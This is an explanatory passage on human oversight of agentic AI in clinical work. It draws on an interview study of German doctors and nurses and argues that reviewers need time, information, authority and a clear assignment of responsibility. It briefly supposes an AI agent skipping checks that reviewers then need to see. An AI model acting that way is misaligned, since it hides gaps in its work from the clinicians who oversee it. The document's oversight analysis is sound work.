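For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors and 14 nurses in Germany about AI agents. Both groups expected to remain responsible for work they had delegated. One doctor said that "in the end it's still me who is responsible", even if the system had made the decision. A nurse pointed out that patients harmed by an AI would come to the staff. Participants also expected checking to take up some of the time agents save, and one nurse worried about being unable to switch off after work while the agent kept running. These were mostly expectations rather than experiences, and interviews with 25 volunteers can't show how common such views are.

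It is fair to hold reviewers responsible only for harm they had a real chance to prevent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A reviewer needs at least three things:

- **Time.** The clinic can measure catch rates at different workloads. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors at 15 cases an hour and 50% at 30, a manager who sets the pace at 30 has chosen the lower rate.
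- **Information.** The reviewer needs the evidence that an approval screen should show, and has to be able to see which checks the agent skipped.
- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to overrule or stop the agent without asking a manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling the AI must not damage a reviewer's career, which it easily could where managers count cases per hour.

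Responsibility also has to rest with a particular person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. A clinic can avoid this by assigning each case to one named reviewer.

Even a good reviewer will miss some errors, as the radiologists did in their daily work. If a clinic's tests show that reviewers catch 70% of wrong actions and it keeps the checkpoint as it is, it has accepted that they will miss three in ten. It shouldn't then blame a reviewer for an ordinary miss. Blame may be fair if a reviewer had enough time but approved a renewal without opening the record.

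*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't in practice judge independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person who lacks the necessary skill, information or time shouldn't count as oversight. A clinic that can't give its reviewers all three should send them fewer cases or stop the agent from taking the action. Otherwise, a reviewer's signature would only make that person answerable for the clinic's decision.
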